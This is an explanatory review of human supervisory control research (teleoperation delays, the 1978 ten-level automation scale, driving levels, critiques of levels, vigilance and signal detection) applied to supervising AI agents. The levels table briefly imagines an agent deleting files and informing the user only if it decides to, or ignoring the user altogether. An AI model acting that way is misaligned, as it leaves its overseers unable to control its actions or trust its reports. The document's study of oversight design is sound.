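# Human supervisory control research and the oversight and autonomy levels of AI agents

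## What is human supervisory control?

In human supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work and steps in when necessary, while a computer controls it from moment to moment. An airline pilot who enters a route into an autopilot works this way, as does an operator in a chemical plant's control room. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the idea in the 1960s for mechanical arms that would operate on the moon or the sea floor. Researchers then spent decades measuring how well people supervise machines. Their findings have a new application now that people hand whole tasks to AI systems and check on them occasionally.

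### Steering an arm through a delay

A teleoperator is a machine that extends a person's sight and grasp to a distant place. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* traces modern teleoperators to Argonne National Laboratory, where R. C. Goertz developed mechanical arms in the 1940s for handling radioactive material. The operator moved a "master" arm outside a shielded cell, and a "slave" arm inside copied the motion. This works well over a few metres because the operator sees and feels each result at once and can correct the next movement. In this arrangement, the person closes the control loop, which is the cycle of acting, sensing the result and correcting.

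An operator who continuously steers a distant arm reacts to where the arm was when the signal left it, and so tends to overshoot. According to Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a command to an arm on the moon and the picture of its effect take 2.6 seconds to make the round trip, and for Mars the minimum is 188 seconds. Delays also occur over much shorter distances undersea, where a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which takes about a second to travel 1,600 metres. The acoustic link also carries little data. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Superman*, put its capacity at about 30,000 bits per second, against 3 million for optical fibre, and calculated that one coarse television picture of 128 by 128 dots would need another two seconds to arrive.

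Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, ran an early experiment on the problem with a simple task. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to more complex ones and found that most operators hit on the same strategy without prompting. They made a movement blind, stopped until the picture caught up, looked, and made the next movement. This "move-and-wait" strategy is accurate but slow. If T₀ is the time a job takes without delay, N the number of moves that end in a wait and d the round-trip delay, the total time is roughly

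T ≈ T₀ + N × d.

A job of twenty moves therefore takes 52 seconds longer on the moon and over an hour longer on Mars. The speed of light or sound fixes d, so only N can be reduced.

Ferrell and Sheridan's solution was to have a computer at the remote site close the fast loop. The computer reads the arm's sensors and drives its motors, so a single command such as "get that object" can cover many small movements without a signal having to travel between the sites for each one. The operator closes a slower loop around this one by setting one subgoal after another. Ferrell and Sheridan added a third loop on the operator's side, in which a local computer simulates the distant arm so the operator can predict what a command will do.

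They also considered building a fully autonomous robot, and gave a numerical reason for keeping a person involved. Suppose the arm has to move block A past a wall and past block B. In their simplified version, with ten possible positions along each direction of movement, a computer planning the whole job by brute force has to consider 2 million states. If a person foresees the obstacle and first tells the computer to move B out of the way, the job splits into two searches of 20,000 states each.

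S. G. McCandlish, working in the same laboratory, simulated an arm on a computer and gave practised operators automatic routines for parts of the task. At first the operators gave no fewer commands in total, and they did worse on the part they still had to do by hand because they took the help as a chance to make the job easier. When a routine had bugs, they kept calling up the display to check that the system was still working.

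### The definition of 1978

By the late 1970s the MIT group was applying the idea to undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the whole problem and is now remembered mostly for its ten-level scale of automation. In the same year Sheridan, Verplank and Thurston Brooks, a graduate student, also defined supervisory control in a single sentence, in which each clause narrows the definition.

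They called it "a hierarchical control scheme", meaning that orders pass down from the person to the computer and reports pass back up. The device at the bottom has "sensors, actuators and a computer", so it can detect the results of its own actions, unlike a machine that only replays a fixed series of movements. It must also be capable of "autonomous decision-making and control over short periods and restricted conditions", but it needs help after that period or in situations that no one has foreseen.

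The remaining clauses describe the person, who monitors the device remotely and so knows the work only through what the displays show. The device is "intermittently operated directly or reprogrammed by a person", so the supervisor acts only now and then, either by taking the controls or by changing the instructions.

Sheridan later dropped the condition that the machine be remote. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a workshop for the US National Research Council, distinguish a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors. The broad sense also includes a computer that only turns a person's commands into detailed actions, or condenses raw data for display, without acting on feedback. They add that a supervisor may be unable to tell whether the computer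 is acting on feedback, because everything the supervisor sees comes through the computer.

### What the supervisor does

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions, which run in a cycle:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should do, in what order, and when it should stop.
2. Teach: put the plan into a form that the computer can carry out. They call this "instructing".
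3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break into the computer's loop to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. Learn: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

The cycle contains shorter cycles. A supervisor monitors and adjusts at very short intervals, returns less often from intervening to teaching, and revises the plan based on experience only at long intervals. The list of functions has varied a little over the years. Brooks and Sheridan ended theirs with trusting the subordinate to act as directed, and Sheridan, in *Automation*, added a separate step of diagnosing problems before intervening. Writers on AI oversight have recently taken up the five functions too.

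A person and a computer can divide a task in two ways. They share control when both work on it at the same time, as when a computer keeps a gripper level while the operator steers it, so that a liquid does not spill. The computer may extend what the person could do alone or reduce the person's effort. They trade control when one hands the task to the other and perhaps takes it back later. The computer may then replace the person or serve as a backup if the person fails.

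Brooks and Sheridan recommend that the equipment be "transparent" under shared control, so that operators can forget about it and feel present at the remote site. When control changes hands, they want it to be noticeable, with a jolt in the control arm or an audible tone, so that nobody is in doubt about who has control.

### Taking a nut off a bolt

SUPERMAN, the system that Brooks built at MIT in the late 1970s, illustrates the functions. It linked a six-jointed master-slave arm to a computer and a console of labelled buttons. The operator taught the system both by pressing buttons and by moving the arm to a position and telling the computer to record that position. One of Brooks and Sheridan's sample programs, NUT-OFF, is fourteen lines long and removes a nut.

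| Function | What the person does | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides that one routine should serve for any nut, wherever it sits, and presses RELATIVE | Treats all later positions as relative to the hand's starting point |
| Teach the turn | Places the hand on a nut and records the position; sets the grip force; turns the hand 180 degrees and records again | Stores both positions and the grip |
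| Teach the test | Enters a short pull along the bolt and a force limit of 100 units | Stores the rule that a force above 100 means the nut is still on |
| Teach the repeat | Enters what follows if the nut is still on: move back, open the jaws, return to the start | Checks the entries for errors and compiles the program |
| Start a run | Moves the hand to a new nut, lines it up and presses a button | Recalculates the positions, then grips, turns, pulls and tests until the nut comes free |
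| Monitor | Watches the arm and the screen | Marks the line it is executing; after a collision, backs away, sounds an alarm and waits |
| Intervene | Presses STOP or pulls on the master arm | Halts, or passes control to the person |
| Learn | Steps through the program line by line and edits it | Runs one command per button press |

The pull makes this supervisory control in the strict sense because it lets the computer determine whether the nut is off, so nobody has to check after every half-turn. A companion routine drops the nut in a box, using fixed positions because the box is always in the same place on the vehicle.

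When an operator grabs the master arm to take over in the middle of a run, it is rarely in the same position as the slave arm, so switching control directly would make the slave arm jump. SUPERMAN prevented this by keeping the offset between the arms at the moment of takeover and then gradually reducing it to zero.

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control on six tasks, including removing nuts, fetching tools and digging. There was no delay and the view was good, which favored manual control. Supervisory control was still faster and less prone to error than three of the four. The fourth, a master-slave arm that let the operator feel resistance, was slightly faster but more prone to error. Only three people attempted four of the tasks, and only one attempted the other two, including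 digging, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. In a sorting task, operators sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm followed the instruction and carried the sample to the wrong bucket.

### The same functions with a coding agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. A coding agent, for example, works on computer programs. The model only produces output such as text, so it acts through tool calls. It writes a request in a set format, for instance to read a file or run a command, and the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose its next step. This is a control loop in which edits and commands serve as the actuators, and files, test results and error messages serve as the sensors.

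Suppose an online shop charges some customers tax twice, and a developer assigns the bug to a coding agent. The developer plans by deciding what counts as a fix and what is off limits, such as the live customer database. The developer then teaches the agent by writing this down in a few sentences, perhaps alongside a file of standing instructions for the project. The agent searches the code, changes a function, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again, much as SUPERMAN turned and pulled.

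Meanwhile the developer monitors the agent by reading the log of tool calls and the changed lines. Before some actions, such as installing outside software, the agent shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that one action. If the agent starts rewriting the wrong part of the program, the developer intervenes by stopping it and either correcting the instruction or fixing the code by hand. In the learning step that follows, the developer may add a rule to the standing instructions or let the agent run future tests without asking.

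The parallel is close, but teaching has changed a lot. SUPERMAN's operator entered every position and branch, and therefore knew in advance what the arm might do. A coding agent works out its own steps from a short description, and the developer may learn the plan only while monitoring the agent. The developer also supervises intermittently for a different reason, which is not signal delay but that the agent works faster than anyone can comfortably read and the developer usually has other things to do.

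Two common phrases describe the person's role. A human is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for a person's decision before carrying out an action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts without waiting while a person watches and can stop it. A permission prompt puts the developer in the loop for one action. Turning the prompts off and watching the log puts the developer on the loop, and a single session often mixes the two. Not everyone uses the terms this strictly. The website Robotics Through Science Fiction uses "in the loop" whenever a person is involved, and equates that with supervisory control. By the narrower definitions, SUPERMAN's operator was on the loop whenever a program was running.

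### Where the evidence comes from

Human factors, also called ergonomics or engineering psychology, is the applied science of how people perform with machines. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how, since the Second World War, its researchers began with the design of dials and controls, moved on to treating the person and the machine as one control loop, and then had to deal with computers that did the controlling. Most of what researchers know about human supervisors comes from industries where computers took over control early: aviation and spaceflight, shipping, nuclear and conventional power, oil and chemicals, and factories with robots.

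Researchers collect data by observing real operations, running large simulators and setting small laboratory tasks. However, they cannot arrange failures in a working power station for an experiment, large simulators are expensive to build and staff, and a laboratory task may leave out the conditions that cause trouble in a real control room. When Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop met in 1983, its members thought that government and industry were adopting computer control whether or not anyone knew how to design it well. They admitted that they knew little about how errors arise between the supervisor and the computer.

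## What did the 1978 scale of levels of automation say, and does it work?

The 1978 scale sets out ten levels of automation, each a different way to divide deciding and acting between a person and a computer. They range from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. Sheridan and Verplank designed the scale for undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, but engineers later applied it to aircraft, trains, power stations and cars. Developers of AI agents have recently written their own autonomy levels.

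Most people cite the wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases it and illustrates each level with the same task. A user wants an AI agent to delete old log files, which record programs' activity, because a server's disk is nearly full.

| Level | What the computer does | The old log files |
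|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user finds the files, chooses among them and deletes them |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The agent lists every log file with its age and size; the user chooses and deletes |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent offers three cut-off dates; the user picks one and deletes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent suggests deleting everything older than 90 days; the user decides, and types the command |
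| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent shows the command and waits for a yes before running it |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The agent announces that it will delete the files in ten minutes unless the user stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | The agent deletes the files and sends the user a list of them |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | The agent deletes the files; the user learns of it by asking |
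| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | The agent deletes the files and mentions it if it judges that the user should know |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent deletes what it likes, when it likes, and the user has no say |

The middle levels are easiest to tell apart when the user doesn't answer. Suppose an agent sends a message about deleting some files, and the user goes to lunch without reading it. At Levels 4 and 5, the files are still there an hour later. At Level 6, they are gone because the user didn't object. At Level 7, they are also gone, and the user comes back to a report of the deletion.

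Suppose one of the old logs is the only record of a break-in. At Level 5 the user has as long as necessary to notice this. At Level 6 the user has ten minutes, and at Level 7 the report is useful only if someone kept a backup. The scale does not account for whether an action can be undone, although for a deleted file this matters more than the difference between Levels 7 and 8.

In the lecture *何のための自動運転* ("What is automated driving for?"), Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018), an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, leaves the final decision with the person up to Level 5 and with the machine from Level 6 upwards. His example of Level 6 is an airliner that detects a sudden loss of cabin pressure, warns the crew, starts a countdown and makes an emergency descent unless they cancel. A crew short of oxygen may be unable to answer, so it makes sense to treat silence as consent. Deleting an old log file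 can safely wait for a person's approval, so Level 5 looks like the better default there.

Level 7 suits actions that cannot wait. If one engine fails and the aircraft starts to swing to the side, an automatic system moves the rudder at once and the pilots find out afterwards. In 1998, Inagaki and colleagues added a Level 6.5 for machines that announce an action as they perform it. A Japanese train-protection system does this when it brakes a train approaching a stop signal too fast.

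### What the short list leaves out

Besides describing ten levels, Sheridan and Verplank's table listed the human's functions and the computer's functions in separate columns. It divided the job into small acts such as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party. Arrows between the columns showed where something passed from one to the other. At Level 5, for instance, the computer selects an action, the selection passes to the human for approval, and the approval passes back before the computer starts.

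The short list has no columns or arrows. The computer is the subject of nearly every line, and the person appears mainly as someone who approves, vetoes or hears about things later. The list doesn't show who asked for the options or what the person needs to see before approving one.

Some of the levels also changed meaning. At the original Level 1, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out, since on an undersea vehicle a machine has to move the arm anyway. The computer suggests a single option at Level 3 in the original, but not until Level 4 in the short list. At the original Level 10, the computer also decides whether the job should be done at all, as if an agent began clearing the disk when nobody had mentioned it. Two people who both say "Level 3" may therefore mean different arrangements.

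Both versions mainly concern choosing an action and carrying it out. They have no levels for finding the log files or working out which ones are old. But even at Level 2, where an agent doesn't yet have permission to delete anything, it can mislead its user by overlooking a folder or misreading a date.

### A level for each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this gap by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels instead of one.

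The collision-avoidance system in airliners makes a good example. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, works out whether one of them is getting dangerously close, and tells the pilot to climb or descend. Inagaki puts this system at Level 4 of the ten, because it makes one suggestion and the pilot can ignore it. He puts a more advanced version at Level 5, in which the pilot presses a button to accept and the aircraft flies the manoeuvre itself. A rough profile of the two looks like this:

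| Stage | Standard system | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: it detects nearby aircraft by itself | The same |
| Analysing it | High: it works out which aircraft are a threat | The same |
| Deciding | Fairly high: it picks one manoeuvre, which the pilot may reject | The same |
| Acting | Low: the pilot flies the manoeuvre | High, once the pilot has accepted |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last stage. The profile also shows that pilots depend on the machine for almost everything they know about the threat, which the label "Level 4" doesn't convey. A pilot who is free to reject the advice has few ways to check it besides looking out of the window or calling air traffic control.

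The model came with a procedure for choosing levels. A designer proposes a level for one stage and first considers how it would affect the people involved, because automation changes their work and may give them new things to coordinate. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and adjusts the level. Parasuraman and colleagues applied this procedure to air traffic control and recommended a lot of automation for gathering and analysing information. For high-risk decisions, they thought the computer should only suggest an option. By the same reasoning, an agent might search for log files without supervision but need approval to delete them.

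Profiles are harder to compare than single numbers. One system is clearly more automated than another if it is at least as automated at every stage and more automated at one or more. But if one does more of the analysis and the other does more of the acting, the model gives no way to rank them. Christopher Wickens and colleagues later combined stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes over a later one. Researchers have used it to predict how well people recover when automation fails.

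### The driving levels

The best-known later scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in January 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) has six levels. A summary from SIP-adus (2018), a Japanese government programme on automated driving, sorts them by who controls the car's motion, who watches the road and responds to it, who takes over when something goes wrong (the "fallback"), and where the system works.

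| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 Conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited conditions |
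| 4 High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a driver could manage |

These driving levels have little in common with the ten levels of 1978. None of them involves suggesting, approving or vetoing, and a "Level 3" car does not resemble a computer that narrows a choice to a few options. In a way they are closer to the four-stage model, since they treat each part of the job separately.

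A level applies to a feature while that feature is switched on, so one car may have features at several levels. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the feature is designed to do, and no measurement is required. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the scale excludes automatic emergency braking and some lane-keeping aids, even though these systems act on a car's speed or steering. According to Technology and Society, the revisions of 2016 and 2018 tripled the document's length, partly by adding examples for ambiguous cases.

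Inagaki and Sheridan raised the most fundamental objection to Level 3 in 2018. At this level, the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system asks. In the basic arrangement, the system disengages some seconds after asking. If the driver is asleep, confused or too slow, nobody is then in control of the car. Inagaki calculates that even with ten seconds' warning, a car at 120 km/h covers 333 metres while the driver is still trying to work out what is happening.

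Inagaki and Sheridan used the 1978 scale to find other ways of handling a request that the driver take over. In a Level 5 version, the car disengages only after confirming that the driver is driving. Otherwise, it keeps control and tries to reach a safe state, such as a stop on the shoulder. In a Level 6 version, the car keeps control and tries to reach a safe state if the driver refuses the request, but disengages if the driver doesn't respond. In a Level 6.5 version, the car announces the handover and disengages almost at once.

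They compared the designs by expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Let p be the probability that the driver takes over in time, a the benefit when that happens, b the benefit when the car deals with the situation itself, and c the cost of a moving car that nobody controls. Then

basic arrangement: U = p·a − (1 − p)·c

Level 5 version: U = p·a + (1 − p)·b

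The second is better by (1 − p)(b + c), which is positive whenever some drivers fail to respond. The Level 6 version is better than the basic one by v(b + c), where v is the probability that a driver refuses. Inagaki and Sheridan treat this difference as the value of the power to veto. The Level 6.5 version ranks last because a driver with no warning is less likely to respond and will probably drive worse.

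The ranking assumes that drivers respond equally often to the first three designs. They may not, because someone who knows the car will bring itself to a safe state may feel less urgency. But the ranking can hold even if far fewer drivers respond to the Level 5 version. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5, c is 10 and 95 per cent of drivers respond. The basic arrangement scores 0.45 and the Level 5 version 0.975. If no driver responded to the Level 5 version, it would score 0.5, which is still higher than 0.45. The more important assumption is that the car can bring itself to a safe state, since the better design isn't available without that ability.

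If a car brakes gently while it issues the request, drivers have more time, and more of them should take back control. By the same reasoning, with the Level 5 version this helps if drivers handle the emergency better than the car would and does harm if they handle it worse.

Inagaki and Sheridan prefer a car that asks the driver for help and manages alone if none comes. The 2016 driving levels don't include this design. It falls between Level 3, where the user is responsible for the fallback, and Level 4, where the system must cope without expecting anything from the user. The 2014 edition included it under "High Automation", and Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either restoring that level or rewriting Level 3 to cover the design. Regulators have since moved in the same direction. UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping since 2021, requires the car to begin a minimum-risk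 manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond.

### The case against levels

The bluntest criticism came from a task force on unmanned vehicles set up by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. Its co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), told the Department of Defense in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The task force thought the military was using too little autonomy, and that one obstacle was the way people designed it.

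The full report, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), gives the reasons. Levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. They also suggest that a vehicle can work at one level for a whole mission, when it actually does several things at once with different amounts of supervision. A drone may fly itself between waypoints while one person aims its camera and another decides where it should go next. The task force also found that using levels as a development roadmap had produced machines with specific functions but little ability to cope with surprises.

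The Defense Science Board proposed examining three aspects of each design instead of using levels. The first is who benefits and who has to coordinate, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. The second is how the division of work changes over the course of a mission. The third is the design's trade-offs. For example, software that finds the best route under expected conditions may be brittle under others, and an efficient planner may lock people into a plan that has gone wrong.

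Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the four-stage model, because it lets a system have a different level of automation at each stage. However, a profile of these levels describes the system at only one moment, so a designer would need a new profile for each phase of the mission. The model also doesn't cover teams with several people.

Shneiderman (2020) objects that the 1978 scale has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings.

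Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich go further and argue that levels don't model joint work at all, because they only record who does what. When two parties work together, much of the effort goes into keeping track of each other, and that effort may increase as the machine becomes more capable. They propose interdependence analysis instead, in which the designer breaks a task into parts and lists the abilities that each part requires. The designer then rates how well each party could do each part alone, from reliably to not at all, and judges whether the other party's help is indispensable or would make the work faster or more reliable.

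The parts of the log file task might be finding the files, dating them, judging which ones someone still needs, and deleting them. The agent can find and date files by itself, though the user could help by mentioning an unusual folder. It can't know that the company's lawyers need the logs from March, so it must have the user's help to judge which files are still needed. The agent can delete files quickly, but the result would be more reliable if the user checked the list first.

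Each of these dependencies becomes a design requirement. The user must be able to see which files the agent has picked, know what it will do next, and tell it to skip one folder without cancelling the whole job. A yes-or-no prompt matches Level 5 of the scale exactly but may not properly meet any of these requirements.

Interdependence analysis takes a lot of work. Kaber (2019) observes in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* that it needs information about what each party can do and how the job will run. David Kaber, an industrial engineer who devised his own ten-level scale with Mica Endsley in 1999, would use the method once designers have a detailed plan or a prototype. Even that may be too early for AI agents, since their abilities can change with the next model.

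Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, ask instead whether levels predict anything. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that the degree of automation had fairly regular effects on performance and workload. Jamieson and Skraaning noticed that only four of the 18 used participants who weren't students, and that in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. They analyzed those four separately and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators.

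The regular pattern disappeared. Routine performance improved with automation in the study of airline pilots, got worse in one of the two studies of military personnel, and showed no relation to automation in the other three studies. The nuclear operators' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would come next, rose with automation, although the usual prediction is that it falls.

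Five studies can't show that automation has no effect on experts. The figures record only the rank order of conditions whose differences were statistically significant, so a real but modest effect in a small group of pilots or controllers would appear as zero. Only the study of air traffic controllers had a figure for how people did after going back to manual control, the situation that worries designers most. Still, a designer who wants to use levels to choose the automation for a power station needs evidence that the levels work in such places, and Jamieson and Skraaning show that there was hardly any.

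They also report that two industries tried levels. Several airlines wrote policies that defined cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. The airlines found that pilots use combinations of the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features that don't fall into any order, so they rewrote the policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suits the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group discussed levels over five or six meetings. Its speaker asked a workshop in 2014 whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody did.

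### The defence

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber agrees that the experiments conflict and that researchers should study more realistic work. He still defends levels because they are handy, because SAE's adoption of a scale shows that practitioners want one, and because human factors has nothing better to give designers yet. He would add a description of how people perform at each level, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

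Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model with poor predictions isn't useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They and Kaber disagree about why its predictions are poor. Kaber's extra detail should help if the levels are too coarse. But if human performance depends mostly on things that levels don't describe, such as what the display shows or how a crew shares its work, finer levels will need more data without predicting any better. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 warning that the data needed for such predictions did not exist and probably never would. The airlines' experience also counts against Kaber, because more detail can't rank features if they have no order.

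Kaber later took the more modest position that the original kind of scale belongs in the concept phase of a project, when designers need to list feasible ways of dividing the work and make a first guess at the consequences. They would then use other methods as the design becomes more detailed. In Kaber's summary of the debate, Mary Cummings considers levels useful only for classifying systems, while Endsley keeps them as one factor among many in a broader model.

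Wickens (2017) defends the four-stage version in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, and argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The simplification is the degree of automation, which puts profiles in a rough order and comes with a trade-off that experiments can test. This is an advantage over the 1978 list, which makes no prediction. But Wickens's model is open to Jamieson and Skraaning's objection, because most of the tests supporting it used students.

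Sheridan came to think that people had made too much of the scale. According to Shneiderman, he remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In 2018 he wrote that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020, *Unsafe At Any Level*), and he gave the driving levels as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

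This fits the 1978 list, which contains no advice about which level to choose. It fits the 2000 paper, which Sheridan co-wrote, less well, because Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The prescriptive part was the procedure of checking the effects on people, the reliability and the consequences of errors. Readers who adopted the ten levels without this procedure had no guidance on which level to choose.

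### Which uses survive

Levels still work for describing a system if the description is specific enough. Users learn little from being told that an agent is at Level 5, but they can understand that it asks before deleting a file and searches folders without asking. The 1978 scale is a good source of such distinctions, especially between waiting for approval and acting unless someone objects. Inagaki thinks the driving levels would have been better called modes, because a higher number doesn't mean a better car.

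Levels can be compared when systems automate the same function. For example, an agent that acts unless vetoed clearly has more authority than one that waits for approval. But there is no way to tell whether the step from level 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, so averages of levels are meaningless. Overall rankings of systems that automate different functions depend on how much weight the person ranking them gives each function.

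The evidence from professional settings doesn't support choosing a level of automation from a scale and expecting a known effect on the people involved. Levels can help a team list its options early on, as Kaber proposes, but the team then has to study the particular task and the people who will do it.

Regulation is the hardest case because levels are so convenient for it. The US road safety regulator adopted the driving levels, although SAE states that they are not a specification and impose no requirements. Canellas and Haga object most to Level 2, at which the driver must do whatever the system doesn't, supervise it, and take over immediately when necessary. They argue that this gives the driver the remaining tasks without checking that a person can do them. They open with the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018 with its driver-assistance system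 switched on. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because Huang wasn't paying attention. Canellas and Haga answer that decades of research had made such lapses foreseeable.

A regulator can still use a level to decide which rules apply to a product, as long as those rules define what the machine must do when its supervisor fails to respond. UN Regulation 157 does this for lane-keeping. Equivalent rules for an agent that deletes files would specify which deletions need approval, what the user must see first, and whether the files remain recoverable.

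## How well do people notice a machine's rare errors?

The errors a supervisor needs to catch are rare, and experiments since the 1940s have found that people miss a larger share of rare errors than of common ones. People also tend to miss more errors the longer they watch, and they check a machine less once it has proved reliable.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more often they missed blips on their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

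*Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for people who plan guard duty at nuclear sites, describes the "clock test" designed by Mackworth. A pointer moved 0.3 inches around a blank dial every second, but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches. Participants watched for up to two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. About one movement in 150 was a double jump, or 12 in each half-hour. Anyone expecting a double jump could see it easily.

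In Mackworth's 1948 results, participants caught about 84 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74 per cent in the second, 73 per cent in the third and 72 per cent in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the work of tank crews, the decline in later experiments was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Even in the first half-hour, Mackworth's participants missed about one double jump in six.

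*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) summarises several variations that Mackworth tried. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another version, participants were also waiting for a telephone call, and after an hour a message told them to try harder. Their detections rose sharply. In a third, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where participants had been told to expect more signals, but this made no difference. The call may therefore have helped because it interrupted the task, and the encouragement may have mattered little. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, groups the call with the rest break as interruptions. It also reports that telling participants how well they were doing reduced the decline in performance over time.

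### Seeing less or reporting less

A person can miss a signal because they barely perceived it, or because they perceived something but did not think it strong enough to report. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two causes.

The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence, such as how far the pointer seemed to move. Signals give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so an ordinary movement sometimes looks larger than a real double jump. The observer therefore reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. A report is a hit if the signal was real and a false alarm if it was not.

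Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from other events, measured in standard deviations. Researchers write it as d′ ("d-prime") and calculate it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. They often express the criterion as β, which is how many times more likely the evidence at the cut-off is to come from a signal than from an ordinary event. A β of 1 is neutral, and a higher value means a more cautious observer.

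Here are two invented observers who start a watch with the same performance and end it with the same hit rate:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| First observer later, less willing to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Second observer later, seeing less | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A low hit rate can mean that an observer is reluctant to report errors or is less able to detect them. The false alarm rate distinguishes the two, because only reluctance lowers it.

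Caution may even be correct. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best criterion:

best β = [P(no signal) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

When one event in 150 is a signal, non-signals outnumber signals 149 to 1. If hits and misses matter as much as correct rejections and false alarms, the observer should report a signal only when the evidence is at least 149 times likelier to come from a signal than from a non-signal. Using a neutral criterion, which means reporting a signal whenever the evidence favors one, is right only if hits and misses matter 149 times as much. An observer who becomes stricter over a watch may just be learning how rare signals are.

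Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion during a watch. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline in detections to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of it in the 1970s and concluded that people consistently become stricter but usually stay as sensitive. In 1979, however, Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, for instance to judge whether a tone was slightly louder than usual.

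In 1995, however, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, including many outside Parasuraman's exception. About two decades later, Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this loss came from how sensitivity, or d′, is calculated. In an easy task, people make hardly any false alarms. If they then become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can hardly fall further, so the calculated d′ drops even though they can still tell signals from non-signals just as well.

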